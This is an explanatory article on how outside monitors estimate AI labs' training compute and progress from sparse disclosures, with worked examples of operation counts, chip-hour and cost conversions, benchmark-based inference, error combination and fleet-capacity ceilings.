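# Monitoring declared AI training progress from sparse lab disclosures

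## What an outside monitor wants to know and what reaches it

Outside monitoring of AI training means estimating how much computation a developer has used to train its models, and how far those models have progressed, without routine access to the developer's internal records. The evidence is mostly reports, which here means any statements a developer makes about its training, including voluntary disclosures, disclosures required by a regulator and statements to investors. Because reports are infrequent and incomplete, a monitor has to estimate what is missing, carry old estimates forward, and decide when to ask for newer information.

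Several kinds of people monitor AI training from outside the labs. Independent researchers have no legal powers and rely on public material. The most prominent group is Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute founded in 2021, which keeps a public database of more than 3,000 machine-learning systems. Regulators can demand documents that the public never sees. Evaluators and auditors examine models under a law or by agreement with the developer. The UK's AI Security Institute does so by agreement, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Early proposals also call for treaty monitors modelled on the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is willing to take in embedded evaluators, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). An evaluator with routine access to the developer's records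 is no longer an outside monitor, but anyone who reads that evaluator's findings still is.

### Basic terms

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

A compute figure means little until the reader knows which stages of training it counts. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage, a model learns to predict a large body of text and other data. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the pretrained model predicts data that the developer kept out of training, so lower is better. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, the developer's software rewards the better outputs, and training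 makes such outputs more likely. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes pretraining as the source of a model's latent abilities and the later techniques as ways of drawing them out. He concedes that loss is an incomplete measure, because step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without changing its loss.

A milestone is a dated event in development, such as the start of pretraining or the first use of a model inside the company. A threshold is a stated level at which a duty or request takes effect. The best-known threshold is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

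### What the estimates are for

A threshold is of little use unless someone can tell which models are above it. Epoch AI compiled a list, current to about mid-2025, of 33 models that it believed had passed 10^25 FLOP. It cites a figure reported directly by the developer as the basis for only one, Inflection-2. It gives no number for eight others, which it judged to be above the threshold from the model's performance or its developer's resources. It named another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. Anyone applying the European threshold from public information at that time therefore had to rely on estimates.

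Regulators chose compute for practical reasons. Ansari lists three: large training runs need physical infrastructure that draws a lot of power, governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted. But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of operations.

Promised pauses also need outside monitoring. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and to stay below them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. A promise that depends on what rivals do is worth little if nobody can see what they are doing, and companies are unlikely to take one another's word for it.

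An outside monitor also wants advance warning of new abilities. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade to a base model with lower loss. He expects more new abilities as loss falls further, but says he does not know what they will be. A monitor who tracks training closely may therefore learn that a jump in ability is near without learning what kind.

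### Three quantities that look alike

Public discussion often conflates the compute used in one training run, the compute used in a developer's largest run so far, and all the compute the developer uses. These amounts can differ by large factors, and evidence about one may be of little use for estimating another.

The European threshold refers to the compute used in one run to train a particular model. This figure leaves out most of the compute used to develop that model. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that developers train many iterations of a model and may release only the final one.

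The largest run so far is a maximum over everything the developer has trained, including models it never released. It can only rise, and the figure for any single run is a lower bound on it. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's summary still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers have added a great deal of hardware since Grok 4's release, and a larger run may well have taken place without anyone disclosing or estimating its size.

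A developer uses compute for research, training and inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total for five developers, in units of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. For December 2025, the median estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million, and 615,000 for SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five. These figures describe capacity, the amount of hardware a developer has at work at one moment. Training compute is an amount of work done, so comparing the two requires multiplying capacity by time and by the share of the hardware that was training the model in question.

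That share can be small. Epoch AI calculates that a million H100-equivalents could carry dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once. It also estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A monitor who assumed that the whole fleet was training one model would greatly overestimate that model's compute. Assigning all of a parent company's compute to its AI lab would also be a mistake, since Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's.

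Money figures have the same weakness. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute among training, research and serving, or its capacity in gigawatts. Investors can tell roughly how much the company spends on building models, but its largest training run could be almost any size that fits within that budget.

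### Orders of magnitude

Monitors usually work on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP is as long as the step from 10^25 to 10^26 because each is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude.

One reason is that training compute grows exponentially. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from four to six. On an ordinary scale, this growth looks nearly flat at first and then rises steeply, but on a logarithmic scale it is a straight line that climbs log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, or tenfold about every 17 months.

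Errors in compute estimates are also better compared as ratios than as differences. When a developer gives too little detail, Epoch AI infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests. It checked this method on models whose compute it already knew. It estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, against a true 1.0 × 10^24, and 2.6 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3 model, against a true 3.8 × 10^25. The Llama error is more than three times as large in absolute terms, but the Llama estimate is much better by ratio, off by a factor of about 1.5 compared with 4.6 for DeepSeek.

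Over all the models in the check, the estimates missed by an average factor of 2.2. That is 0.34 on the logarithmic scale, or about six months of growth at the frontier, which indicates how precisely such an estimate can place a developer in time. An error of this size can also change whether a model appears to cross the European legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI used test scores to estimate Claude 3 Opus's training compute at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a miss of 2.2 in either direction gives a range of 0.7 to 3.5 × 10^25, which includes the threshold.

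### The present, the future and what nobody has declared

Estimating the present differs from forecasting, even when both use the same trend line. A monitor who extrapolates from last March's report to today is estimating how much compute a developer has already used. The developer's own records contain that figure, so one honest disclosure would settle it. A forecast also depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. To project how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, Epoch AI had to make assumptions about the future price of computing, the length of training runs and how developers would divide compute among models, and its projections ranged from tens to hundreds.

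Declared progress is whatever a developer has reported. Undeclared progress is everything else, such as models still in training, models used only inside the company, and failed runs. Some of OpenAI's undeclared progress became declared in November 2026, when Pachocki published the company's record of pretraining loss. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the chart includes an internal model ahead of GPT-6.2, the best model OpenAI had released. Outsiders had no measurement of the internal model before then. Legal duties alone do not close the gap between declared and undeclared progress, since the European, American and British arrangements that Ansari reviewed all relied on developers' self-reported figures. None had an independent technical way to check that those figures were accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

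### The channels

Technical papers, in which developers describe how they built a model, are the most natural place for a compute figure, but they often lack one. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the official documentation of 41 releases, all of them models whose weights anyone can download, and found that only two met the criterion for disclosing the compute of the final training run. The criterion is strict, and some of the documents that failed it gave chip-hours or a compute budget without enough detail about the method or the stage. Those partial figures are still of some use to a monitor. Comparing successive releases in the same family, Islam and Zaman counted ten cases in which a compute item dropped out and six in which one appeared.

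A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. System cards help a monitor date progress and see what a model can do, but compute is not their main subject.

Posts and remarks by staff follow no schedule and have no set content. For instance, Epoch AI's entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet uses a comment by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

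A company must publish a document called a prospectus before it sells shares to the public, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains, and regular securities filings follow once the shares trade. The regulator may see a draft long before anyone else. Anthropic (2026) submitted its draft confidentially to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on June 1, and the public version appeared in late October. An amended version with third-quarter figures followed on November 2, and trading began on November 19, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

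Public legal reports are documents that a developer must publish by law, such as a description of how it manages serious risks. Confidential legal reports go only to an authority and may cover a safety incident or a crossed threshold.

| Channel | How often it arrives | Who may read it | What it bears on most directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical papers | With some releases | Anyone | One run |
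| System cards | With most major releases | Anyone | Ability and release date |
| Posts and remarks by staff | Irregularly | Anyone | Whatever the author chooses |
| Prospectuses and securities filings | Around a listing, then quarterly and yearly | Anyone, though regulators may see drafts first | All compute, usually as spending |
| Public legal reports | At a release, or when the developer revises a policy | Anyone | Risk management |
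| Confidential legal reports | After a set event, on a schedule or on request | The authority | Incidents, thresholds, sometimes one run |

### Why so little arrives

Commercial secrecy is much of the reason so little reaches an outside monitor. Developers typically treat pretraining measurements as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (2026), and Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's gave competitors a clearer view of where the company stands. Developers also have little incentive to disclose more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on disclosure and found training compute among the topics on which they are most opaque. Five large American developers all ranked in the middle, and the researchers suspect that such companies want to avoid ranking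 low but gain nothing from ranking high.

The average score in that index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from new indicators and a different set of companies, so it is weak evidence that any particular developer became more secretive. There is more direct evidence for AI21 Labs, which disclosed a training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and no figure the year after. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) found that 84% of language-model use went through models whose developers had released neither a training compute figure nor downloadable weights. The paper counted either one as enough for outsiders to estimate a model's environmental impact.

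The law has required little so far. A US executive order of October 2023 made developers report training above a compute threshold, but a new administration revoked it in January 2025. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has since had companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and has given government bodies powers to check their claims. Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) call this approach *Trust but Verify*. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. These state frameworks focus on risks and incidents, which a developer can describe at length without publishing a running total of its compute.

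## Estimating the compute of a single training run

Developers that don't publish a compute figure often publish other information that a monitor can use to estimate it. The monitor can work from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Cost and energy figures can also be converted into chip-hours, though less reliably. Test scores are a last resort. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out the rules for the institute's model database. Its researchers count operations from the model's design when they can, because estimating from hardware usually requires a guess at how efficiently the chips worked.

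### Counting operations

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. As *ForgeTrain* (2026) explains, this pass costs twice as much, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass. One carries the error back to the previous layer, and the other finds the adjustment to the layer's own parameters. Two operations forward and four backward make six:

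C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens processed, including repeated passes over the same data.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. For these models, N should include only the active parameters, the ones that process a given token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens and that each token passes through 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. The formula gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A monitor who used all 671 billion would get 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times as much and far above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

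The main work the formula leaves out is usually attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in the text, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. In an exact count for a model with 0.5 billion parameters reading 4,096 tokens at a time, *ForgeTrain* attributes 18.8% of all operations to the core of this step. The share tends to be smaller in large models, because the number of parameters grows faster than the attention work as a model gets wider. For example, *Apertus* (2025) reports 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP for Apertus 70B, an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which is 7% more than the formula's estimate of 6.3 × 10^24.

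An error of 7% rarely matters unless the estimate is close to a threshold. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's two V4 models, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the European threshold. An omission proportionally as large as the one for Apertus would put the model above the threshold. The later stages of training, which the European rule also counts, might do so too.

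The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for developers of general-purpose models accept an estimate of training compute based on either an operation count or chip use. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions and to report a figure that, in their best judgement, is accurate within 30%. A developer with a model as close to the threshold as V4-Pro could therefore honestly report a figure on either side of it.

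Mistakes about units can distort a compute estimate more than leaving out the attention operations. Some sources count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while Epoch AI counts them as two. Epoch AI and the Commission both ignore numerical precision, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one.

### Chips and hours

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

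C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the chip's specified maximum. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 1,979 trillion operations a second for an H100 at 8-bit precision. At 16-bit precision the maximum is half that, about 990 trillion. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that training achieves. It is below 100% because chips wait for memory and for data from other chips, and because some minor steps take measurable time but add almost no operations. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30–50%.

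Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI wrote that training the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip), but did not state the precision or utilisation. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and 16-bit precision, at which a V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is 2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

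A developer can replace the last two factors with a measured speed. *EngGPT2* (2026) does this for the language model of the same name, multiplying the average speed in each phase of training by the GPU-hours in that phase (a GPU is the most common kind of AI chip). The phases add up to about 250,000 GPU-hours and 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, far below the European threshold. Nearly all the hours were spent on pretraining with Nvidia A100s, which have a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations a second, so utilisation averaged about 20%. An outsider who knew the hours and assumed 40% utilisation would have estimated twice the true figure. In the stages after pretraining, the chips ran at about 25 trillion operations a second, or 8% of the peak.

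Compute is harder to estimate for mixture-of-experts models, because their chips have to exchange more data. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) made 100 comparisons between models matched in size and length of training. At the median, models with 4, 16 and 32 experts needed 1.17, 1.44 and 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as models with one expert. A monitor who assumed the same utilisation for all of them would overestimate the compute by roughly those factors. The models were tiny, with at most 590 million parameters, and large developers work harder at efficiency, so the overhead in frontier models may well be smaller. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) cites measurements in which communication took up 32% of training time and utilisation fell from 32.5% to 27.9%.

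Developers also often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when the backward pass needs them. The chips do this extra work, but the Commission lets developers leave it out, and the factor of six doesn't include it either. A hardware measurement would therefore be higher than an operation count even if both were perfectly accurate.

The method often fails at the first input because developers don't disclose which chips they used. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026), a study by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, searched the documentation of the platform's 4,000 most-downloaded models for the chips used in training and found that they varied widely and were sparsely disclosed.

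### Two methods on the same run

The Apertus report gives enough detail to compare the two methods. The main run took around 6 million GPU-hours on Nvidia GH200 chips, which have the same peak speed as an H100. At the 16-bit peak, 6 million hours would yield 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developers' count of 6.74 × 10^24 implies a utilisation of 32%. If they had published only the hours, a monitor assuming 30–50% utilisation would have estimated between 6.4 × 10^24 and 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. That range includes the true value, but it also includes the European threshold, so the monitor could not have determined whether the run exceeded it.

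In the same report, the developers estimate that the run would realistically take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs once the system was working properly, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. This estimate allows for overheads, whereas the figure of 6 million leaves out failures, downtime and the time spent loading the model. At 40% utilisation, the larger figure gives 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the developers' count. A monitor therefore needs to know whether "GPU-hours" means hours of productive training or hours for which the developer held the chips.

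The same comparison is possible for two of Meta's Llama 4 models and for DeepSeek-V3, which trained on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) collects Meta's figures but warns that the token counts are approximate and that training on images adds compute they do not capture. The table below uses the formula to estimate each model's compute. The last column gives the utilisation, as a share of the 16-bit peak, at which the reported hours would produce that compute.

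| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute from the formula | Chip-hours of pretraining | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6 million | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.66 million | 35% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 5.0 million | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.38 million | 26% |

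Three of the four are below the usual range of 30–50%. A monitor who had only the hours and assumed 40% would have overestimated the compute for all four, by factors of about 1.2 to 1.7. Four models are a small sample, and all come from developers who publish a lot, but a starting assumption nearer 30% would be reasonable for mixture-of-experts models.

The utilisation figure for DeepSeek-V3 depends on which peak one uses. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, where the chip's peak is twice as high, and measured against that peak the utilisation is only 17%. Confusing the two peaks therefore causes a twofold error. Comparing the implied speed with the chip's peak still exposes gross errors. If all 671 billion parameters had been active, the chips would have had to run at more than six times their 16-bit peak.

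### Money and energy

Dividing a training run's cost by the price per chip-hour gives the chip-hours, which the hardware method converts into an estimate of compute. This is easy when the developer states the price. DeepSeek reported that the full training of V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours and multiplied that by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get a cost of $5.576 million, so dividing the cost by $2 recovers the hours.

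An estimate of training cost can be far off if the price per GPU-hour is unknown, even if everything else is right. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict the GPU-hours and cost of training DeepSeek-V3. The prediction of about 2.5 million GPU-hours was within roughly 10% of DeepSeek's figure, but the predicted cost of $2.9 million was only about half of what DeepSeek had reported. The prediction's implied price of $1.16 per GPU-hour accounts for nearly all of the cost gap.

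"Cost" is also ambiguous. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) calculated training costs in several ways. One method multiplied chip-hours by historical cloud prices. Another added the value the hardware lost during training to the cost of electricity. The cloud-price method gave results about twice as high on average. For GPT-4, lost hardware value and electricity came to $40 million, the hardware cost for the model's whole development came to $90 million, and the training hardware cost $800 million to buy. A monitor who mistook the purchase price for the cost of the run would overestimate the compute by a factor of 20.

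Cottier and colleagues estimate the cost of training a model from the chips used. They consider their individual estimates accurate only within a factor of three to four for models trained on GPUs, and within a factor of five for models trained on Google's own chips, which Google does not sell (both are 90% ranges). Estimating the chips used from the money spent is unlikely to be more accurate, because it depends on the same uncertain prices.

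Energy can be converted to chip-hours in the same way as cost, by dividing by power per chip instead of price. The right power figure depends on where the energy was measured, because other server parts, cooling and power distribution also draw power. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) multiplies GPU energy by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment and by 1.2 for the building, or about 2.1 in all. For the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model, 1.12 million H100-hours used 1.51 GWh at the data-centre level, or 1.35 kWh per chip-hour. Epoch AI's rule for estimating power starts from the H100's rated 700 watts and applies overheads of 1.82 and 1.08, which gives 1.38 kWh, within about 2% of the paper's figure. Mistaking the data-centre figure for the energy of the chips alone would overestimate chip-hours by a factor of 2.1.

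Apertus again shows how such errors build up. Its developers estimated that pretraining used 5 GWh, assuming 560 watts per chip module over the full 90 days. A monitor with only those two numbers would infer 8.9 million chip-hours and, at 40% utilisation, about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold, whereas the developers' own compute figure is two-thirds of the threshold.

Carbon figures require one more conversion, from emissions back to electricity. For the two Llama 4 models, Meta reported 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide by a location-based method, and zero by a method that credits its purchases of renewable energy. The location-based figure is of some use to a monitor, but the other is not, because it would be zero for a run of any size.

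### Benchmark scores

To infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, Epoch AI uses models of known compute to fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches that model's score. Combining many benchmarks reduces the noise, and so does leaving out models from a less efficient generation. For the leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

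Estimating compute from benchmark scores is least reliable for a model trained in a new way. Epoch AI's own check found an average error of a factor of 2.2, which looks almost as good as a hardware estimate, but the models in that check were fairly similar to one another. DeepSeek's V4 report contains a clear example of the problem. V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which implies 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek compared its base version with that of V3.2, which descends from V3, has the same 37 billion active parameters, and therefore took at least V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. V4-Flash scored higher on 17 of 24 benchmarks. A curve fitted to the older generation would wrongly give V4-Flash the higher compute estimate on most of those tests.

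Estimating compute from a model's scores alone can also produce too low a figure. Grok 4 used more pretraining data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some observers suspect that it lacked rivals' improvements in training methods.

Compute estimates based on benchmark scores become less precise as scores approach the maximum. Suppose the score S, between 0 and 1, follows the logistic curve S = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))), where x is the logarithm of compute, x₀ is the value of x at which S is one half, and k sets the steepness. A small error in S then produces an error in x that is 1/(k·S·(1 − S)) times as large. This multiplier is 4/k at a score of 50% and about 21/k at 95%, so the same error in S produces an error in x about five times as large at the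 higher score. This matters because monitors most want to know the compute of the best models, which score near the top of many benchmarks.

Reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning raise scores too, without adding to pretraining compute. Epoch AI also warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

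### How errors combine

All these formulas multiply their inputs, so their errors add up on a logarithmic scale. If a monitor is 90% confident that an input is within a factor f of the truth, the interval extends by ℓ = log₁₀ f on either side. Independent errors partly cancel, and their intervals combine as

ℓ(total) = √(ℓ₁² + ℓ₂² + ℓ₃² + …)

Suppose that a monitor knows the number of chips within a factor of 1.3 and the length of a run within a factor of 1.2, and takes utilisation to be between 30% and 50%, which is within a factor of 1.3 of 39%. The base-10 logarithms of these factors, ℓ, are 0.11, 0.08 and 0.11. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.18, which corresponds to a combined factor of 1.5. If all three errors were at their limits and in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of 2.

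The least certain input accounts for most of the error in the compute estimate. If the monitor knew the number of chips only to within a factor of 3, the total would be uncertain by a factor of 3.1, and learning the exact length of the run would barely change that. The monitor therefore gains most by investigating the least certain input or asking the developer about it.

Errors in the parameter and token counts do not cancel when they share a cause. A monitor who has a rumoured parameter count N but no token count might use the Chinchilla rule, which suggests about 20 training tokens per parameter. The estimated compute C is then 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so an error of a factor of 2 in N becomes a factor of 4 in C. The rule itself is also unreliable. Applied to total parameters, it gives 13.4 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion, and 32 trillion for V4-Pro, which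 was trained on 33 trillion. But its estimate is too low by a factor of 5.6 for V4-Flash and by a factor of nearly 11 for Apertus 70B. Developers often train smaller models on far more tokens than the rule suggests because small models are cheaper to run.

### Epoch AI's confidence labels

Epoch AI gives the entries in its database one of three labels, each of which stands for a 90% interval around the compute estimate. The last column of the table converts that interval into time, using the fivefold yearly growth of frontier training compute.

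| Label | Within a factor of | Range around an estimate of 10^25 FLOP | Equivalent growth at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | 8 months |
| Likely | 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 | 17 months |
| Speculative | 31 | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 | 26 months |

An entry counts as "Confident" if the developer reported the details directly, or if the only assumption is a routine one such as utilisation. MedBERT, a medical language model, may belong under "Likely". Its developers reported that training took one week on one V100, but they didn't report the precision or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units, and these unknowns could change the estimate by a factor of four. "Speculative" estimates depend on plausible ranges for unreported quantities. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example, because its estimate relies on second-hand accounts of the hardware and the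 length of training.

A single confidence label covers compute, parameters and dataset size and reflects the least certain of the three, so the compute figure may be more accurate than its label indicates. But even the best label allows an error of a factor of 3, while the Commission asks developers for estimates within 30%. A public estimate can reveal that a developer's figure is far off, but it usually cannot show whether that figure is within the Commission's margin.

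### One remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet

A single sentence from a developer can greatly narrow the range of compute estimates. In early 2025, Anthropic contacted Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, after he published a piece that mentioned its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. According to Mollick, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company said that the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger.

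The part about 10^26 FLOP is a censored report, one that gives only a bound, and by itself it is as consistent with 10^24 FLOP as with 9 × 10^25. The cost supplies a lower limit. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid $1.50 to $2.50 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024, with a median of about $1.95. If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $50 million, the geometric midpoint of $32 million buys about 16 million chip-hours at the median price. At 39% utilisation of the 16-bit peak, that gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Combining the uncertainty in cost, price and utilisation by the rule above gives a factor of 1.8 in either direction, or about 1.2 to 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

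The two halves of the message are consistent. At the same price and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost around $140 million, well above a few tens of millions.

The estimate depends on what Anthropic meant by "cost to train". If the sum included experiments and failed attempts, the final run used less compute than estimated. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. At the upper end of that range, the central estimate would fall to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold. If Anthropic trained at 8-bit precision, the run could have used up to twice as much compute as estimated. Even with these uncertainties, Anthropic's one-sentence remark is enough to estimate the model's training compute to within roughly one order of magnitude.

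### When there is no report

If a developer has disclosed nothing about a training run, a monitor can still estimate an upper bound on its compute by multiplying the developer's entire computing capacity by the longest plausible training time and the highest plausible utilisation.

Capacity estimates start from chips, power or money. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how the institute estimates chip sales from earnings reports, company statements, analysts and the press. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). H100-equivalents measure peak 8-bit speed relative to an H100, so a chip 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3. The number in operation at that date depends on how long installation takes, and would be about 16 million if it takes three months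 or about 12 million if it takes six.

Power gives a tighter estimate for one developer, OpenAI, which disclosed computing capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. An H100 with its share of server and other equipment draws about 1,450 watts. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and performs as much computation as 2.53 H100s. So 1.9 gigawatts would run 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100, and 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200. Epoch AI arrives at a median of 1.74 million by assuming that OpenAI's mix of chips follows Nvidia's sales, after a delay for installation, and by allowing for rounding and for a 10% chance that the capacity figures include cooling.

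As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion and got 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Annual spending is a poor measure of capacity on a particular day when capacity is growing fast.

The evidence for other developers is weaker. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own. Reported spending suggests a lower ratio, since Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers several explanations, including that Anthropic's capacity may have grown late in the year and that the Amazon and Google chips that make up much of it may cost less. An Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, provides some support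 for the higher figure, since it alone held about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

The table lists Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. Its last column gives the most compute a single 90-day run could use, assuming the upper end of each interval, 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in millions (90% interval) | Main evidence | Ceiling for one run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
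| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Its own power figures | 8.4 × 10^27 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share | 9.8 × 10^27 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | A rival's memo, data centres | 6.6 × 10^27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share | 6.3 × 10^27 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Two large data centres in Memphis | 2.7 × 10^27 |

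Training at 8-bit precision could double these ceilings, and a longer run would raise them in proportion. The ceilings are also a year old. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to grow their computing power about fourfold during the year. Epoch AI reported in October that the capacity of new AI chips sold worldwide was doubling every nine months.

Chip ownership doesn't reliably show who can use the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of SpaceXAI's two Memphis data centres, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A monitor who assigned chips to their owners would have credited SpaceXAI with capacity that Anthropic was using.

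### Why capacity bounds a run but does not measure it

The ceilings in the table are 5 to 20 times Grok 4's training compute of roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Most of the gap probably comes from the assumption that a developer would use every chip to train one model for three months. In 2025, OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and training, and the rest to serve customers.

The share of a fleet used for a given run could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 50%. This 25-fold range is wider than the combined errors in chips, time and utilisation, so better data on chips would barely improve the estimate.

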